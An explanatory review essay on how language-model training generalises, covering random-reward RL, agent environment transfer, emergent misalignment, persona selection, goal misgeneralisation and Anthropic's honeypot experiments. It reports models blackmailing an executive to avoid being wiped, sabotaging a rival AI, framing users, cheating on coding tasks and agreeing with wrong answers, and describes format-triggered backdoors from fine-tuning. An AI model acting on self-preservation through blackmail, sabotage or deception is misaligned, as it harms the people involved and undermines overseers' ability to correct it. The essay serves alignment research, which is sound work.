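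One explanation is that training strengthened a useful behaviour the model already had. The RL algorithm clips each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of a response. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favours behaviour that was already common. This model often reasoned by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers. The frequency of code reasoning rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

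Another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards cause models to recall stored answers.

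Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards have also helped on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. Two copies started at 3.5% on generated arithmetic, but after the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards, later ones improved only with correct rewards, and copies from midtraining sometimes improved with random ones.

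Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to elicit an approach that the model already had, and some of the random updates then strengthened it.

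Results from the best runs are too favourable, though, because picking those runs requires knowing the right answers. In a related experiment, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards also don't work for every model or task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. In a control run by Wang and colleagues, they lowered Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score by 1.3 points, so the gains from ScaleLogic did depend on correct rewards.

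Some unrelated training may help so much because of elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do. This may be why training on island puzzles helped Yang and colleagues' model so much with mathematics. But elicitation has limits. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), RL reduced mistakes in elementary arithmetic and logic but did not meaningfully reduce errors in high-school mathematical knowledge.

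### The environment and the interface

Agents face a further difficulty because each environment presents information and accepts actions in its own way. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Xi and colleagues also used two of these, WebShop for shopping and ALFWorld for household tasks. In the other two, the agent pushes a box to a target on a grid (Sokoban) or runs experiments in a simulated laboratory (SciWorld).

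The model had almost no success in SciWorld at first, so Liu and colleagues first trained it with SFT on records from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They then trained it with RL in one environment at a time. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| RL environment | Held-in gain | Average held-out change | Characters per state | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
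| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

All twelve held-out scores fell, so the better training environments in this study were the ones that lowered scores less. Realism didn't help. ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory work more than Sokoban's box-pushing does, but the agent trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0 in SciWorld and the one trained on Sokoban scored 13.0. Liu and colleagues think it matters more how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task needs.

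Four environments are too few to establish this from the table alone. ALFWorld training also produced the largest held-in gain, so that agent may have lost more elsewhere simply because training changed it more. When Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent longer, until its held-in gain reached 68.4 points, its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, which is still less than the ALFWorld agent's loss but no better than the WebShop agent's.

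Liu and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, in which they changed only the amount of information. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to about half of the training episodes. This raised 11 of the 15 held-out scores. For example, an agent trained in WebShop with the added text scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 when trained without it and 21.9 before RL. Having to ignore the irrelevant text probably made the agent less dependent on the exact form of WebShop's pages.

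Transfer also depended on whether the agent wrote out its reasoning. An agent that trained in ALFWorld without doing so still gained 51.3 points there, but scored only 1.0 in WebShop, compared with 30.5 for the agent that did. The way a puzzle was presented could also decide whether training worked. RL on Sokoban produced no meaningful gains when the model received the board as a matrix, so Liu and colleagues listed the coordinates of the walls, player and box instead. The puzzle was the same either way, so an apparent lack of skill can partly be difficulty reading the interface.

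### Imitation and reward

Early comparisons strongly favoured RL over SFT. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. The RL models generalised to the changed tasks, while the SFT models seemed to have memorised the training rules. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast after training on mathematics. This is probably because RL reinforces some of the model's own responses, while SFT trains the model to imitate text from another source.

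In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-4B on correct proofs for the same logic puzzles that they used for RL. The SFT model did better on new puzzles, scoring 97.3% against 90.3% for the RL model. But SFT lowered the average score on the eight benchmarks from 49.4% to 24.1%, a transfer ratio of −0.40, while RL raised it to 55.7%.

The content of the examples probably accounts for much of this damage. The proofs showed only the finished argument, without search or false starts. Correct answers from the SFT model averaged 6.6 statements, and those from the RL model averaged 50.5. The SFT model seems to have learned to write down short proofs, which works poorly on problems whose solution isn't obvious. The SFT run also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may have made the damage worse.

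With better examples, SFT can carry over further than RL, as it did when Maniparambil and colleagues used puzzle solutions full of planning and checking. SFT also often makes RL possible. Chu and colleagues needed it to stabilise the format of their models' answers, and Liu and colleagues needed it to get any success in SciWorld.

But after SFT, later training can do more damage to skills that the SFT data left out. Liu and colleagues' SFT data included WebShop but not Sokoban. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 in the model that had gone through SFT, and from 34.4 to 15.0 in the one that had not. After RL in ALFWorld, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.8 with SFT and rose from 12.5 to 14.0 without it. Whether a skill carries over therefore depends less on the choice between SFT and RL than the early comparisons suggested, and more on the content and coverage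 of the examples.

### Five predictions for alignment data

The predictions below are inferences. The experiments behind them trained skills, and conduct may behave differently.

1. Data that resemble a test will improve results on that test far more than conduct in unlike settings. Most transfer ratios for skills were low, even after training on rich logic puzzles. Training on conversations about electricity grids should therefore help most with conversations about electricity grids, and a good result there would say little about conduct elsewhere.

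2. Data that force the right reasoning can beat data that are nearer to the test. One-answer functions helped Pang and Wang's model because guessing rarely solved them. The equivalent for conduct would be a case where a simple habit, such as always refusing, gives the wrong response and only weighing the reasons gives the right one.

3. A variety of tasks and formats will widen transfer, as long as the variety changes what the model has to do. New kinds of logical rule and cluttered pages both helped, but more functions of the same kind did not. A thousand grid conversations with different names and numbers would probably add little.

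4. Bringing out conduct that the model learned about in pretraining will carry further than teaching it something new. Human writing contains countless examples of honesty, so a little training might affect many situations. A rule that a developer has just invented has no such background. This is the least certain of the five, because some of the most striking examples of elicitation may have been memorisation.

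5. A change of interface, such as from chat to tools, can cancel the gains. A model that has learned to give good advice about an approval rule may not follow the rule when it appears as one line in a long file and the model is choosing commands. Training that includes tools and long files should reduce this loss.

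## Is a disposition learned in the same way as a skill?

The five predictions assume that a model learns conduct much as it learns a skill. The main reason to doubt this is that narrow training can change a model's conduct in almost every situation. Agents trained on shopping tasks improved mostly at shopping, but a model trained to write insecure code began to talk about harming people.

### Emergent misalignment

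Jan Betley and his coauthors discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They used SFT to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one subject, then tested it on 44 varied prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user who needed money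 quickly asked for ten ideas, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Training on wrong answers in every subject made the model broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers to the same questions did not, so the subject and format of the data can't explain the effect. Another control kept the same unsafe code and changed only the request. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a model does not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code.

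RL can also produce the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned on other subjects. The reward was only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. But not every narrow fault spreads this way. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the same misalignment test, although it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

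Misalignment can spread far beyond the kind of request used in training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful responses to one kind of request about one subject, such as requests for medical advice. They then tested the copies on requests for advice and for critique, about both medicine and sports. The average rate of misalignment was 6.7% before training and between 81% and 86% afterwards, depending on the training data. These averages include the kind of request used in training, but even if every answer of that kind was misaligned, the other three kinds must have averaged about 75% or more. If the rise in misalignment is counted as the gain, the transfer ratio is at least 0.7, whereas most of the ratios for skills were between 0 and 0.2.

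Harmless training data can also change how a model behaves outside the trained task. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name from the 19th century that is no longer used. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It said that the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

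Training a model in an ordinary skill can also change its conduct. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors. In some of the examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at these problems and at related remainder calculations. It also became more likely to agree with wrong answers about mathematics, and about capital cities and medicine, where the new skill was of no use. It did so even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The results varied a lot between runs, and the effect was strongest in mathematics.

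### Why the change spreads

The most popular explanation is that training changes which character the model portrays. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call this the persona selection model.

During pretraining, a model learns to portray many personas by predicting text by and about a huge number of real and fictional people. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict how this story continues, the model needs some representation of what David wants and how far he would go to get it. Post-training then refines one of the personas the model has learned, the assistant that users talk to.

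Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is probably not a competent, ethical helper, and may well be malicious. Training on such code gives more weight to personas that would write it, and these personas also behave badly in other ways. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions, which would explain why changing the request prevents this wider misbehavior.

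Betley and colleagues describe the bird experiment in similar terms, using Bayes' rule:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

How likely a persona is after training depends on how well it predicts the training answers and how likely it was beforehand. A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names, so the data nearly rules it out. A 19th-century speaker would give those names, but so would a modern assistant that becomes a 19th-century speaker only when someone asks about birds. The data can't distinguish between these two, so their relative likelihood depends on how likely each was before training. The 19th-century speaker was more likely, because pretraining text contains many such speakers and probably nobody who becomes one only to name birds.

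If the general 19th-century speaker was a thousand times as likely as the narrow one before training, it will still be a thousand times as likely afterwards, however many bird names the developer adds. Only a different kind of example, such as a modern answer to a question about the telegraph, could change the ratio. But Bayes' rule only approximately describes training. Betley and colleagues call their explanation post hoc and have no general method for predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

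Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them. The most influential was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

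In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

These experiments show that the features affect behavior, because changing a feature changed what the model did. They don't show that training activates a single, complete malicious persona within the model. In GPT-4o, strengthening the "toxic persona" feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did increase errors. Models trained on different wrong answers also misbehaved in different ways.

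### Why a narrow fault is harder to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why this rarely happens. Different fine-tuned models turned out to share one internal representation of general misalignment. A narrow version also exists, but the researchers had to add a penalty to make a model learn it. In outline, training then minimises

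error on the bad advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects

The divergence, called KL divergence, measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The general version achieved a lower loss (a smaller training error) than the narrow one, was more stable when disturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. Training pushes a model towards lower loss, so a model that can fit bad medical answers more easily by being bad in general will tend to become bad in general. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so this outcome was not obvious.

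Azarbal and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine. Mixing in about 300 examples of good conduct on other subjects did not prevent broad misalignment unless the examples were weighted so heavily that they interfered with what the model was supposed to learn. A KL penalty on the same examples worked better than any of the more complicated methods they tried. The difficulty of stopping conduct from spreading is the opposite of the one with puzzles, where it was hard to get a skill to spread.

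Good conduct can also spread quickly, at least when a model has only recently lost it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code instead worked slightly better, and the model was then less likely to write insecure code than it was after training on health advice. The general disposition recovered with training on either subject, but the specific coding habit improved more with training on code.

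Askin and colleagues also found that good examples of almost any kind removed most of the misalignment. They suggest this was easy because the models had already been through extensive safety training. If so, these experiments show how easily a model returns to a character it already had, and teaching it a better one could be much harder.

The persona explanation gives another reason for caution. An assistant that sabotages code is surprising, so each example is strong evidence that the assistant is not the usual helpful character. The usual assistant would give a polite, sensible answer anyway, so training on one changes little. This is an inference rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that conduct data should focus on cases where a very good assistant and an ordinary one would respond differently.

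### Limits of the effect

Emergent misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's representations of test questions before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. Askin and colleagues mapped the differences more systematically, using every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They trained a model on harmful responses in one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both tell the user what to do.

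Some prompts also give the model little opportunity to misbehave. Harmful but coherent advice about a risky investment is much easier to write than a harmful but coherent summary of a passage about mathematics. A low rate of misalignment in summaries therefore doesn't prove that the disposition failed to transfer.

Askin and colleagues also ran a version with no harmful content. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid kinds of answer, labelled one of them "misaligned", and fine-tuned the model to give that kind in a single subject. The change spread further to other subjects when the model had already learned the task well. On the hardest task, the "misaligned" rate in other subjects was 20% of the rate in the trained subject when about a third of the pretraining answers were of that kind, and 37% when all of them were. The training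 data contained nothing about villains, so some of the spread must have another cause. One possible cause is that a well-learned task uses the same internal computation in every subject, so changing that computation affects all of them, which would make conduct like a skill in that respect.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to restore good conduct almost immediately, but that this was mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The fast recoveries in other studies might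 be partly due to similar accidental differences between examples.

For developers, the most important limitation of these experiments is that they use only narrow data. *Narrow finetuning is different* argues that this exaggerates the effects. If every training example is about medicine, nothing in the training penalises strange behaviour on other subjects. Narrow data can also make a topic unusually prominent. One of the essay's contributors had trained models on documents containing false facts, and the models sometimes mentioned these facts where they were barely relevant. After the researchers mixed in generic text, the models still treated the facts as true but seemed less prone to bringing them up.

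Mixing also helped in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. With the dataset size fixed, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad health advice, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%. Developers normally mix conduct data with many other kinds, so the side effects should be weaker than the original experiments suggest. But according to the essay, commercial post-training is itself much narrower than pretraining, so the problem doesn't disappear.

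Mixing can also hide a change instead of removing it. Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and it began to act like Hitler in general. They then gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model trained on this mixture acted like Hitler only when a prompt used the format.

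### A skill that transferred without its goal

However, there is also evidence that a skill can carry over when the intended goal does not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

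The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, so nothing had corrected it. Training on many generated levels had made the agent good at the game but had not taught it to go for the coin.

Varying the coin's position did help. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game, where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large area before the agent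 stopped relying on the corner.

Another of their experiments shows that it can be hard to guess what an agent has learned. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. Both choices fit the training data, which never separated colour from shape.

Unlike these agents, which started from scratch, a language model has already been trained on many texts in which people want coins for their own sake, so it may be more likely to learn the goal that a person would have in mind. CoinRun is therefore weak evidence about how often language models learn the wrong goal. It is better evidence that high reward and varied levels don't guarantee the right one.

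### Models as mixtures of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a similar failure in language models. An abstract from the ICLR 2026 conference presents the same work as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. A policy is a rule for how to respond to each prompt, and a conditional policy responds differently in different contexts. They treat the model as a weighted mixture of such policies:

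π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and each policy's weight w is the probability that the model uses it. RL can raise the model's reward by changing the weights without changing the policies. In a simple version of the mixture, the push on each policy is w × (r − r̄), where r is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. A policy with above-average reward on the training tasks gains weight, whatever it does on other tasks.

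To test this, the researchers created two policies called Alice and Bob. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, while Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. SFT on 1,500 examples taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as each policy about half the time. The researchers then trained the model with RL only on questions tagged A.

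| | Accuracy on questions tagged A | Accuracy on questions tagged B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After RL on A | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The model now answered as Alice every time. RL had selected the policy that did well on A, and that policy happened to refuse B. RL hadn't taught the model anything new about the questions, since Gemma's accuracy was about 0.65 before any of this training. When the model was trained on B instead, RL selected Bob and accuracy on A fell to zero. The same thing happened with a 27-billion-parameter model, and with two different sets of questions in place of the tags.

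In another version, the tags were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025 and then 2026 made the model answer them correctly, but its accuracy on 2027 questions remained zero. A developer who keeps retraining on recent failures could likewise find that each round fixes only the cases it covers.

Barzdukas and colleagues built these policies into the model deliberately, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They note that their account is closely related to the idea that a language model is a mixture of personas. In both accounts, training selects from behaviour the model can already produce. The change is broad if the selected character behaves the same way everywhere, and narrow if it behaves well only in certain situations.

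The bird data led to a general change because hardly anyone in human writing lives in the 19th century only when naming birds. Good conduct is different because human writing includes plenty of people who behave well only when someone is watching. Examples of the assistant behaving well under supervision fit these people as well as they fit a sincerely good character. The argument for why bad conduct spreads therefore doesn't guarantee that good conduct will.

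### Do skills or values generalise further?

People who think about AI risk were arguing about this question before most of these experiments were run. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In his view, many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, and these lessons work in new situations because the same logic and physical laws apply there. He compares this to an attractor that pulls learning systems towards competence, and sees no similar pull towards human goals because a competent system can pursue almost any goal. He expects AI systems at some point to become very capable far outside their training, while the good conduct they learned in training does not generalise as far.

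His main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, partly by giving them a desire for sex. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay written at the company Goodfire AI, explains the difference between skills and dispositions by how a model's errors get corrected. Suppose a model has learned the false belief that answers involving logarithms usually start with 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations will fail, and the model can trace the error and fix it. Suppose instead it has learned to be kind but also to make people dependent on it. This doesn't affect the bridge, and nothing else in the outside world reveals a mistake. If the model reflects on its desires, it will judge them by the values it already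 has.

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the opposite. He uses "alignment" mainly to mean the ability to judge outcomes, which is usually easier than achieving them, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Human writing is full of discussion about values, so a language model learns about them in pretraining with almost no added effort. The reward models that developers use to score responses are often small additions to a much larger model, which suggests that judging takes little extra training. A cautious system can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, but no equally simple rule exists for acting well under uncertainty. Millidge adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it.

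Soares could accept nearly all of this. He expects models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but says this tells us little about what they will pursue. He and Millidge disagree about whether a system's good judgement of values will come to control what it does. Millidge treats this as a fairly manageable engineering problem, though he admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that an agent might find flaws in the model that scores it.

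Current evidence supports part of each argument. Emergent misalignment suggests that models have learned a broad concept of good and bad conduct, as Millidge would expect, and that this concept can affect their actions. But training on a few thousand bad answers can make it steer them towards bad conduct, which is worrying. Kutasov and colleagues also describe models that recognised blackmail in their own reasoning and went ahead anyway, which shows that judgement doesn't always control action. None of these experiments tests what Soares predicts about much more capable systems. He acknowledges that his view is inconvenient in this way, since he doesn't expect much more warning before the problem appears.

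### When a disposition should behave like a skill

The persona experiments fit the prediction that conduct familiar from pretraining will generalize further than conduct new to the model. For familiar conduct, the model needs only to portray a character it has already learned. The training data still has to select that character, and it doesn't always do so. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved AIs led to similar scores on more realistic tests.

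We should expect narrower learning when the conduct requires something new. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. These traits are rare in fiction, so a model has few characters with them to draw on. The arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue may be a useful comparison, since RL failed there when pretraining contained almost nothing for it to build on.

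Good intentions are also not enough when the right action is hard to identify. The assistant advising the power grid's security architect had to weigh an attack in progress against the risk of another blackout, and to know who should decide. A model could sincerely respect human oversight and still get this wrong. This judgement depends on knowledge and reasoning, so it will probably transfer as unevenly as other reasoning does.

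Conduct that can conflict with completing a task, such as honesty, is the most worrying case. If honesty never prevents a model from completing its task, a disposition to be honest and a disposition to complete tasks will produce the same answers in training. RL on demanding tasks may even favour the second, because a model with that disposition will take every opportunity to earn more reward. The training data can distinguish the two only if it includes situations where honesty means failing at the task. The CoinRun result gives some hope that developers won't need many of these, since moving the coin in 2% of the levels made a large difference.

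## Does training on scenarios that resemble the failure fix it?

After its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in staged tests, Anthropic trained models on good responses to thousands of similar situations. This worked poorly when the responses merely avoided the bad act, and much better when they also gave ethical reasons. A far smaller set of conversations that looked quite unlike the tests worked about as well as the training with ethical reasons, and did better on a broader assessment.

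### The three tests

The tests are honeypots, staged situations in which a model can misbehave to benefit itself or advance its goal. They measure agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions a model takes while using tools on its own.

In the blackmail test, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company. In one version its assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reads in the company's emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It could threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a later model, describes two more tests. In one the model can sabotage a competing AI's research, and in the other it can frame a user for serious crimes to gain wealth or power.

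Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. Most of the training experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of attempts, averaged over the three tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the model's safety training, which was almost entirely chat without tools. When they ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, so more of the same data was unlikely to help.

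### Training on similar temptations

The team used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected the model's responses, had another model discard every transcript in which the first model took the unethical option, and used SFT on the remaining transcripts (about 10,000, or 30 million tokens). The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

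This training barely improved conduct in the situations it imitated, which is worse than you would expect from the puzzle results. Training in a simulated shop at least made agents very good at shopping there.

One likely reason is that the model learned little from the transcripts. They were its own responses, and it already behaved well in most attempts, so training largely repeated what it would have done anyway. In many of the responses, the model also ignored the chance to misbehave. It might have done so because it had good values or because it didn't notice the chance, and we can't tell which from the training data.

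Selecting transcripts by their outcome can also leave unwanted habits in the training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training on transcripts of agents doing harmless tasks. In a later test, the rate of leaking information rose from 4.6% to 11.0% when Claude had written the transcripts, and to 15.5% when Google's Gemini had written them from the same instructions. Blackmail stayed near zero. So how an agent does a task can affect the behavior of a model trained on the transcripts, even when nothing in them is harmful.

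Kutasov and colleagues then improved the responses by adding an instruction to the model's system prompt, the text it reads before a conversation, while it generated them. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without it. The best version of the instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on these responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the difference wasn't due to the number of examples. Increasing the better data to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

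### A plain refusal and a reasoned one

Two published excerpts show what the added instruction changed. In the first, written without it, the model inspects fishing boats and competes with a system called NeptunAI for all the repairs in a region. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging NeptunAI. Most of the excerpt is about an urgent propeller repair, NeptunAI's safety failures and what the model could lose. The model refuses near the end, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks.

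In the second excerpt, written with the instruction, the model is responsible for the security of donor materials and could alter performance data to avoid losing out to another system. It calls this falsifying records. It writes that the comparison is unfair because the two systems have very different workloads, but it doesn't treat this as permission to cheat. It plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation openly, object to how the decision is being made, and raise the matter through proper channels.

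Both models decline and give a reason, but the second addresses the best argument for cheating and finds a legitimate way to act on it. The first spends most of its response arguing for its own survival, then doesn't act on that argument. Because SFT trains on every token of a response, it would also teach the model to write that argument, which is much like the reasoning that precedes blackmail. This might explain why such transcripts helped so little, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

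The reasoning in the better responses wasn't purely ethical either. The second model's response also mentions that unauthorised changes are grounds for termination, which is a reason to fear being caught. And the added instruction supplied a policy as well as a way of reasoning, because it called for leaving decisions to humans, which is what the blackmail test requires. So we can't attribute the whole drop from 15% to 3% to including reasons.

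Other research supports the value of training on reasons, using different measures. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on responses that contain a refusal, a rationale, or both. Models trained on the rationale alone were less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. A model that has learned only to refuse has to rely on how a request sounds, because its training didn't explain what would make the request dangerous.

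*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model to reason from written principles worked better than Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model criticises and revises its own responses. The advantage held for principles and subjects absent from the training data. When the model refused a request, it gave principled explanations and offered alternatives more often than models that were only prompted. But the two training methods differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

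### Advice on someone else's dilemma

In Kutasov and colleagues' next dataset, "difficult advice," the user faces the temptation instead of the model. The power grid conversation described earlier comes from this dataset. The assistant only gives advice. It has no tools and no rival, and nobody is about to shut it down.

Three million tokens of the advice data reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, which had taken 85 million tokens of the honeypot data. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the result as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.) Kutasov and colleagues call this a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Some of that gain comes from shorter examples. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, while the published grid conversation is little more than a third as long. If that conversation is typical, the advice data still needed only roughly a tenth as many examples.

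The dataset took six steps to make:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude rewrite the prompt to improve it, for instance by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
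5. Generate a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 did the writing, because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. The team then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the result with all steps included. Without step 6, it was 19%, close to the 22% before training.

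The dilemmas alone did very little. A model trained on conversations about norms and oversight, with responses written under an instruction to follow the constitution, still misbehaved almost as often as before. The data worked only after a second pass brought the responses closer to the constitution. No published example shows a response before and after this pass, so it is hard to say why the rewriting helped. It may have supplied better reasons, removed bad advice, or made the assistant's character more consistent.

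The model's habits from the advice training carried over to the blackmail test. In one transcript, it lists five options, including threatening Kyle, telling his superiors about the affair, and complying. It rejects the threat as coercion and telling his superiors as gossip irrelevant to the decision. It then notes that the company's leaders have approved the wipe, and accepts it. Before the training, the model had treated its goal as an excuse for blackmail, but afterward it wrote that having a goal doesn't justify every means of reaching it.

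### Did distance from the test help?

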